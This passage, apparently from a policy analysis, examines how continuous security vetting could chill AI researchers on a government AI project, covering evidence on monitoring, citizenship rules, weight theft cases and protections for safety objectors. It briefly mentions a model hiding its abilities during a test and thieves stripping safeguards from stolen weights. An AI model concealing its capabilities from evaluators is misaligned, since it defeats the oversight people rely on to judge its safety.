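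It is harder to say whether fear keeps people out of treatment. Health.mil describes the research on stigma and use of care as mixed. *Heterogeneity in Unmet Treatment Need and Barriers to Accessing Mental Health Services* studied service members in serious distress. Most of those who reported an unmet need for treatment had received some in the past year, even though fear for their careers was one of the most common reasons they gave for not seeking it. On the other hand, *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military* reports that when the Army began testing confidential alcohol treatment in 2009, soldiers who had access to it used it. Some of them might have accepted ordinary treatment anyway.

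### Polygraphs at the weapons laboratories

Staff at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories resemble AI researchers more than soldiers do, and many hold clearances. In 1999, officials suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of passing nuclear secrets to China. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. While the case was open, Congress ordered polygraph tests for laboratory staff in the most sensitive programmes, and in 2000 it extended the tests to thousands more.

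Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia protested at public hearings, calling the polygraph tests unscientific and saying that good people would leave or refuse to come. In September 2000, former members of Congress Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton reported on the disappearance of two classified hard drives at Los Alamos. They found that morale and productivity had suffered badly, and blamed the combined effects of the Wen Ho Lee case, a wildfire and the search for the drives. The National Research Council committee that estimated how many loyal employees would fail a polygraph also warned that agencies could lose skilled people who feared a false result. The Energy Department sharply reduced its screening in 2006.

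Little of this evidence comes from measurement. The scientists who testified wanted to stop the tests, and so much happened at Los Alamos in those two years that nobody could isolate the effect of polygraphs. The protest is also some evidence against a general silencing effect, since people with clearances publicly criticised their own security regime. Record checks may bother scientists less, since a false alert is easier to disprove than a failed polygraph.

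### Scientists after the China Initiative

The data on academics is better, though most of them have no clearance. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. In several cases, prosecutors accused university scientists of hiding links to Chinese institutions rather than of spying. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, often because they feared making a mistake on a disclosure form.

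The answer about grants is the most relevant to clearances. These scientists wanted to leave the part of their work where a mistake could ruin them, and were not planning to break fewer rules. A cleared researcher might similarly turn down a foreign conference to avoid the paperwork.

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey had no earlier results to compare with, and it took place during a pandemic that had increased hostility towards Asian Americans. Xie and colleagues did find in publication records that more scientists of Chinese descent were moving back to China, but better jobs there could explain some of the moves.

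Lee and Li (2021) surveyed 1,949 faculty members, postdocs and graduate students for the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 12% of the others.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used the publications of about 113,000 US scientists, rather than the scientists' own accounts, to study the effects of investigations into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. Afterwards, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. This is the strongest evidence in this section that scrutiny can affect research, although some of the decline may have come from losing collaborators or grants rather than from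 greater caution.

### Monitoring at work

Two meta-analyses pool the results of many studies on the electronic monitoring of employees, for example with software that counts keystrokes or records calls. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (2023), 94 samples | Siegel and colleagues (2022), 70 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.01 |
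| Stress | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | – | 0.09 |

On average, monitoring did not improve performance. Monitored employees were slightly more stressed, but the correlation was 0.11, which means monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The two reviews drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

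Surprisingly, the figure for rule-breaking suggests that monitored employees break slightly more rules. Resentment could be the cause, but employers may choose to monitor workplaces that already have a problem, and monitoring software finds misconduct that would otherwise go unseen.

In contrast to the meta-analyses, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) found that monitoring reduced misconduct. It followed 392 US restaurants over time as they installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour. Like continuous vetting, the software searched records for specific signs of wrongdoing. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses concern monitoring of how people do their work, which continuous vetting does not cover. The restaurant study is therefore better evidence that the checks could deter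 misconduct, but it provides no evidence about dissent or treatment.

Ravid and colleagues also found that employees had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less intrusive. DCSA publishes the categories of records it checks, but clearance holders can't see the rules that trigger an alert.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

Files Edward Snowden leaked in June 2013 revealed how the government monitored the internet, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after.

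Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. After the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, views fell immediately by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the analysis, and their earlier upward trend reversed. Marthews and Tucker (2017) studied the same period using Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries, after asking people to rate how sensitive each term was. Searches fell for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for terms that people considered personally sensitive.

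Reading about terrorism is legal, so people seem to have given up something harmless. Interest in a subject can also fade for other reasons, which are harder to rule out with only 48 articles. Neither study followed individuals, so it's unclear whether many people became a little more careful or a few stopped altogether.

### What carries over to clearance holders?

Unlike Wikipedia readers, clearance holders signed releases consenting to checks. Officials have argued that automated checks go no further than what holders had already accepted, ClearanceJobs reported from a conference panel. Consent makes the checks fairer, but it doesn't stop people from changing their behaviour. Clearance holders also have more reason to be careful, because their careers are at stake and most Wikipedia readers had nothing to lose.

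Clearance holders also chose jobs that require vetting. People who would hate the checks may never apply, or may leave early, so those who remain probably react less than the general public would. If so, the harm is to recruitment, and a study of current holders would miss it. Leidos, a large contractor, surveyed 300 people interested in cleared jobs and interviewed 16 current and former clearance holders. It found that stigma and misinformation about mental health persist, according to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*. The sample is small, and Leidos has an interest in making the jobs more attractive.

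Clearance holders should know the rules better than academics knew how prosecutors would read a grant form. But training doesn't guarantee this, and people can only be cautious about rules they think exist. RAND's *Perceptions of Mental Health Confidentiality Policies and Practices in the U.S. Military* included a survey of active-duty troops, around 56% of whom wrongly believed that commanders hear about a missed mental health appointment, according to Task & Purpose.

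Some caution is what the government wants. Tricia Stokes, then a senior DCSA official, told the same conference panel that "self-reporting wasn't working". If people now report an arrest because they expect an alert anyway, the programme has succeeded. The same expectation could also produce changes that help nobody:

| Area | A change the programme intends | A change that would be a cost |
|---|---|---|
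| Money | Fewer missed payments | People avoid a justified lawsuit because it creates a record |
| Travel | Fewer unreported trips | Fewer trips |
| Friendship | More foreign contacts reported | Fewer foreign friends and colleagues |
| Treatment | Earlier care for serious conditions | Less ordinary counselling |
| Dissent | Fewer leaks of classified material | Fewer complaints through lawful channels |

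### A study that could tell them apart

Travel would be the easiest to study, because the government already knows how many trips people take and how many they report. Suppose that a group of clearance holders takes 400 foreign trips a year and reports 300 of them, or 75%. A year after the group learns that officials compare flight records with reports, there are two possible results:

- The group takes 400 trips and reports 380, or 95%.
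- The group takes 310 trips and reports 300, or 97%.

The second result has the better reporting rate, but people have stopped taking 90 trips. An agency that measured only the rate would take this for a success. (The numbers are invented.)

The study would also need a comparison group. Nearly all clearance holders are already enrolled, so researchers can't compare them with similar people outside the system. They could instead vary what people know about the automated checks. An agency could send a randomly chosen half of its cleared staff a plain notice explaining what the checks cover and stating that they don't cover medical records. The other half would get the notice a year later. If more people in the first half went to counselling during that year, a misunderstanding had probably been keeping some of them away. A second notice, about how quickly arrests and debts produce alerts, could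 test deterrence in the same way.

Such a study would have to be large. If 10% of staff normally see a counsellor each year, researchers would need about 14,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. This is feasible because DCSA covers several million people. The researchers should work outside the vetting system and receive only group totals, or people might reasonably see the study as another check.

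Dissent is much harder to measure because formal complaints are rare. If one person in 1,000 complains to an inspector general each year, a study would need about 360,000 people in each half to detect a 20% drop. Even then, the drop might mean that people had less to complain about.

An anonymous survey could get around the small numbers with a list experiment. Researchers give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "I kept quiet about a problem at work this year because I was worried about my clearance". If the first half average 1.9 true statements and the second half 2.1, about 20% of people kept quiet for that reason. Nobody has to admit it individually, which matters when respondents are under continuous vetting.

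## What would continuous vetting mean for researchers on a government AI project?

There is no public evidence that the US government runs a classified project to build the most advanced AI models. Some AI researchers are already under continuous vetting because they work at the nuclear weapons laboratories or on AI companies' classified contracts. Plans from 2026 could add many more. The leverage these checks would give the government depends largely on whether a researcher who lost a clearance could find comparable work.

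### What exists and what is only proposed

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that some of its researchers with security clearances would advise on how the national laboratories used its models. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). AI companies are also hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend against foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). Some of these recruits may still have clearance eligibility on record from their old jobs. It is unclear how many AI company staff hold clearances.

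The nearest thing to a government AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department, which runs it, plans to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models so that scientists can work faster on problems in energy, materials and nuclear security. The order calls for strict vetting of users and outside collaborators but leaves the procedures to the department. Much of the science is unclassified, so many users probably won't need a clearance.

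The department already has a large vetting system that a classified AI project could use. Jamison reported that nearly 121,000 cleared staff were enrolled, but it is unclear how many of them work on AI.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of such work by about 2028 and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site.

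The government's own steps are more modest. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their AI, including by "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early October, and it is unclear whether the agencies met it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also mentions high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. A classified project would need both, but they could equally serve agencies that only use commercial models.

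Two proposals in Congress concern the Pentagon's AI suppliers. S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September, would require the largest suppliers to report how they vet staff and protect their models, and to recertify this every 90 days. In the House, Jackson (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance for companies on vetting and insider threats. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

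### Jay Clayton's two roles

Jay Clayton became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), and so sets clearance policy for the whole government. On 4 October, Trump also named him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates federal AI policy. Gold profiled him two weeks later in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026), and there was no sign by the end of November that he had left either post.

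The Force is a policy group and does not build models. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management. Kupor sets the rules on suitability for federal employment, so he and Clayton, two of the four people leading the government's AI effort, also write the rules for vetting its staff. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Clayton shares responsibility with the secretaries of War and Energy and the director of the National Security Agency for the partnerships that offer AI companies help with vetting.

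This arrangement could help a new project, because the same officials could quickly agree on who needs vetting and how thorough it should be. But Clayton's AI role gives him an interest in rapid progress, while his intelligence role makes him responsible for protecting the people being vetted. In September, he told CNBC that no American should think pausing AI development was a good strategy, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), but some of the researchers he would want to recruit disagree.

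Supporting a pause is not a security concern under the adjudicative guidelines. Clayton's influence would come through general rules. For example, he could order more frequent checks on people who work with AI models or require them to report more of their foreign contacts.

### Who would be checked?

Security Executive Agent Directive 6 applies to "covered individuals", a term the Security Executive Agent defines broadly to include contractors, subcontractors, licensees, grantees, experts and consultants as well as government employees. But a person is covered only if they need eligibility for classified information or for a sensitive position, so receiving government money isn't enough.

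The definition also covers some people at private companies who receive classified information under a separate government programme for sharing threat warnings with owners of critical infrastructure. An AI company's security staff might come under continuous vetting this way even if the company did no classified research.

Applied to AI staff, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Person | Under continuous vetting? | What the person could lose |
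|---|---|---|
| Federal employee who trains models for a classified programme | Yes | The job, and pay during a suspension |
| AI scientist with a Q clearance at a weapons laboratory | Yes | Classified work, and probably the job |
| Company engineer who installs models on classified networks | Yes | Classified work, but perhaps not the job |
| Professor who advises a classified project two days a month | Yes | The consultancy, but probably not the university post |
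| University researcher with a federal grant for open research | No, unless the grant requires eligibility | Nothing through vetting |
| Company researcher who maintains a model for an agency but sees no secrets | Only if the agency treats the post as sensitive | Access to that model, and perhaps the job |
| Company researcher with no government work | No | Nothing through vetting |

The sixth row is the hardest to settle. A sensitive position must be "within or in support of an agency", and its holder must be able to do material harm to national security. Someone who could sabotage a model the military relies on arguably meets both conditions. Someone who trains a model for the public probably doesn't, even if stealing the model would help China, because that work doesn't support an agency. The government would need a contract, a new law or a very broad reading of the directive to cover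 that person.

### Three ways to employ a researcher

#### Federal employee

A civil servant depends on the government more than anyone else in the table does. The government both employs and vets them, so it can suspend them without pay or try to dismiss them as unsuitable.

But a good AI researcher in the civil service may also find it easiest to leave, because most federal pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year and AI companies often pay several times as much. A researcher who took the government job out of conviction would still lose the work they believe in.

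#### Cleared contractor

Most researchers on an Energy Department project would fall into this group, because contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories. The department usually suspends a clearance first, so a scientist at Livermore could spend months away from classified work before a judge heard the case.

An AI company's staff are in a better position for now. A company that does mostly commercial research can move an engineer to unclassified work during a suspension, while a firm that depends on classified contracts may have no other work to offer. This would change if an AI company moved its best models into a classified facility.

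New staff would also have to wait for a background investigation. The most thorough investigations took an average of 82 days in the quarter to June 2026, not counting adjudication. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. A researcher with several other offers is particularly likely to give up.

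#### Company researcher without classified access

If an agency makes the post a sensitive position, the researcher faces the same guidelines and checks as a clearance holder, and gets at least whatever appeal rights Executive Order 12968 makes available. Courts would probably offer little help. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended the *Egan* decision to two Defense Department employees, an accounting technician and a worker at a military shop, who held sensitive positions but had no access to classified information.

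Companies could also do the vetting themselves with the government's help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an analysis on a site about national security law, suggests three levels:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would face questions about their contacts and travel in certain countries.
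- The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would fill out a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting against criteria adapted from the thirteen guidelines.

This is a sensible way to match the checks to the possible harm, but it has a serious gap. California law requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell the employee, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law stops companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

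The researcher would then have very little to challenge. No agency would have granted them eligibility, so none would have to send a statement of reasons before the company removed their access, and the company might not know the reasons either. A researcher with no clearance could therefore have fewer protections than a colleague with a Top Secret clearance.

### Foreign citizenship

The citizenship requirement would exclude more AI researchers than any other part of vetting. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. The share who are foreign citizens is lower, because some have become US citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad.

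Suppose a company has 100 leading researchers, 45 of whom (an invented figure) are not US citizens. If the government moved the company's work into a classified project, the project would lose those 45 on the first day, before any automated check had run.

As a narrow exception, Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give a non-citizen limited access to classified information for a particular programme if the agency has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise. Investigators must be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life, and the information can't be more secret than what the United States would release to the person's own country. Defence contractors can't use this exception for Top Secret material or nuclear weapons data.

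A British specialist could plausibly qualify for some projects, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly couldn't, because the United States does not release classified information to China. Naturalised Americans can hold ordinary clearances, and dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify anyone.

Non-citizens could also lose their work even if their project isn't classified. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security warns that the department could do the same with other models, and cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff from frontier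 models.

Individual vetting looks fairer than a ban of this kind, since it can distinguish between people from the same country. But it also gives the employer and the government a lot of power over someone on a work visa. People on an H-1B visa, the main one for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If they lost their job because of a secret recommendation, they might have to leave the country before they could find out why.

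### Family, travel and foreign colleagues

Naturalised researchers would face the most questions about relatives. An engineer whose parents live in Shanghai can get a clearance, but the adjudicator would weigh her ties to the United States against how often she calls her parents, whether she supports them financially and what they do for a living.

Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, clearance holders normally have to submit their plans for private foreign travel and wait for approval before they go. Agencies can refuse a trip they consider too risky. A researcher with family abroad would need permission to visit them for every funeral, wedding and illness, while a colleague without family abroad might need it only for a yearly holiday.

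Researchers would not usually have to report ordinary contact with foreign colleagues, such as a conversation about a poster at a conference. The same directive requires people to report any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence officer, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, such as a close friendship with a co-author in Montreal. Top Secret holders must also report a foreign roommate who stays for more than 30 days, which could matter to a young researcher who shares a house in San Francisco with people from other AI companies.

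These rules matter because foreign services can approach people in AI through their private lives, and officials may learn of it only if people report their own relationships. Officials therefore have to be reasonable with people who do.

AI researchers learn a great deal from people at other institutions, so excessive caution would also harm their work. In the survey mentioned earlier, many scientists of Chinese descent wanted to avoid federal grants for fear of making a mistake on a form, and some would probably avoid a classified project for the same reason.

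### Drug use

Federal law bars agencies from granting a clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. That includes recreational cannabis, even in California, where the largest AI companies are based and state law allows it. A researcher who smokes cannabis on weekends would have to stop before joining and abstain for as long as they held the clearance.

Past use is easier to resolve. The Director of National Intelligence told agencies in 2021 that past recreational cannabis use was relevant but should not decide a case on its own. Someone who last used it two years ago and discloses it has a good chance of being cleared.

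There don't appear to be reliable figures on drug use among AI researchers. Automated checks would rarely reveal it unless it led to an arrest, so a researcher who kept using cannabis in private might never trigger an alert. But anyone who knew about it could report them, including a former partner or a rival.

### Shares, cryptocurrency and outside work

Owning shares in an AI company is not a security concern. But many AI researchers have become rich very quickly, and the vetting includes checks for unexplained wealth. Top Secret clearance holders must report an unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. A researcher who sells $3 million of OpenAI shares can show where the money came from with the paperwork from the sale.

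Cryptocurrency can be harder to document. A researcher who bought bitcoin in 2013 through an exchange that has since closed may have no record of where the money came from. If the researcher also failed to pay tax on the gains, an otherwise harmless investment becomes a problem under guideline F. An account with a foreign exchange may also count as a foreign financial interest that the researcher has to report.

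Shares would cause a different problem for federal employees, because a criminal conflict-of-interest law bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances. An employee who owned Anthropic shares could not normally help decide whether the government should buy Anthropic's models. Selling the shares would solve this, but employees of private companies often can't sell when they like. The law doesn't generally apply to contractors' staff, which is one reason a researcher might prefer to join a project through a company.

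Guideline L, on outside activities, could affect people who write about AI in their spare time. It covers paid or unpaid work for foreign organisations, and service to any organisation, including an American one, that analyses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A researcher who volunteers for an AI policy think tank might fall under it. The concern is easy to mitigate if the researcher asks first and the security office finds no conflict, but this gives an official a say over activities that an AI company might not ask about.

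### The security case for checking people who can reach model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. So one employee with the right access could in principle give a foreign government the result of years of work.

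There have already been serious cases at AI companies. On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, prosecutors say he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. No court has tested these claims yet.

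Continuous vetting might not have caught him. None of the seven categories of records would show a hidden recorder or a private conversation with a foreign royal. Travel data might have shown trips to Saudi Arabia, but a Saudi citizen has ordinary reasons to go there.

An earlier case gives more support for the checks. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while working with companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there while he was in China. Comparing flight records with his reported travel could have exposed the deception quickly.

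Checks would also be more practical for this group than for millions of clearance holders. If 200 people had access to the weights, investigators would have ten cases a year at the 5% alert rate assumed earlier. They could examine each one properly, including the person's computer activity, so the cost and the delay for innocent people would be manageable.

Vetting is still a poor substitute for limiting access. Former OpenAI staff said that anyone who could open the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, NDTV reported. Giving fewer people such access, logging what they do and requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights would protect against thieves with clean records. Limiting access would also mean the government needs to monitor fewer people's private lives.

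### Two researchers with different outside options

Two hypothetical researchers, Priya and Tom, each earn $400,000 working for a contractor on a classified AI project. Priya has a standing offer from an AI company at the same salary. Tom has spent years on a system that exists only inside the project, and the best job he could get elsewhere pays $150,000. Both would need two months to start a new job, and Tom would then need three years to get back to his old salary.

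Both have noticed that a safety test went badly. They believe that objecting would raise their chance of losing their clearance by five percentage points. The expected cost of objecting is the added risk multiplied by what they would lose:

| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay during two months without work | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| Lost pay over the next three years | $0 | $750,000 |
| Total loss if the clearance goes | $67,000 | $817,000 |
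| Expected cost of a five-point higher risk | About $3,300 | About $41,000 |

Tom would have more to fear from the same alert than Priya, because he could lose about twelve times as much money. He could work this out himself, so an official wouldn't have to threaten him.

A researcher's alternatives depend on more than pay. If the government concentrated all frontier research in the project, Priya's outside offer might still pay $400,000, but if she took it, she could no longer work on the most advanced models or influence how people use them. Someone who chose the field for that reason could give in to pressure despite the higher salary elsewhere. Several companies now compete to build frontier models, so leading researchers have real alternatives and the government has fairly little leverage over them.

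Priya's position could also get worse while she stays. She can't publish classified work or describe it to a new employer, so after five years her public record may look thin. If she loses her clearance, she will have to disclose that whenever she applies for another one. And if AI companies adopt government vetting, a bad vetting result on the project could count against her at the company that made her the offer.

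If nobody else can run the project's largest training system, Priya's manager has a strong reason to listen to her and get an alert resolved quickly. But the manager may not make the final decision. Being almost irreplaceable protected Oppenheimer only until the bombs were built and officials who disliked his advice came to power.

### What happens to someone who raises a safety objection?

Researchers outside government can appeal to the public. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A cleared researcher could probably sign such a general statement but could not support it with classified test results. The researcher might also have to submit an article for review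 before publishing it.

Companies also limit what their researchers can share. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the design of its models. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. They told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

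The case did not involve clearances, which shows that an employer can remove a critic without using the clearance system. On a classified project, though, the same conduct could have much worse consequences. Telling an uncleared outsider about a classified design could be a crime. A dismissal for mishandling an employer's information could also count against a later clearance application, even if the applicant thought the dismissal was unfair.

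A cleared researcher can lawfully take an objection to managers, an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. The law against clearance reprisals protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A report of a failed test, backed by a written record, would probably qualify. A report based on a general belief that the project is moving too fast might not, although some of the most important safety objections may begin as general beliefs.

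The official who receives the complaint then has to understand it. Few people can judge whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test, and many of those who can don't have clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer made a similar point about outside testing organisations in November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before their release. The agency's reviewers could properly assess the technical merits of a researcher's objection if the law covered the project's models and the reviewers were independent of the people running the project.

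A manager who wanted to silence the researcher could do it more easily by taking away her access to the model, or to the computers she needs for experiments, than by using an alert. She would keep her clearance and salary but could no longer collect evidence, and she would have nothing to appeal.

Company staff may eventually get more protection from the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar retaliation against employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses or specific dangers to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It is unclear how the bill would apply if the government, rather than the company, took away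 a person's access.

The project could also reduce the government's leverage by contract. Suppose it guaranteed an unclassified research job, starting immediately and paying $350,000 a year for three years, to everyone who lost a clearance without committing a crime. Tom's loss would fall from $817,000 to $150,000, and the expected cost of his objection would fall from about $41,000 to $7,500. The guarantee would cost little if revocations were as rare as officials say. The new job would have to keep the researcher well away from the model weights, in case the suspicion behind the revocation was correct.
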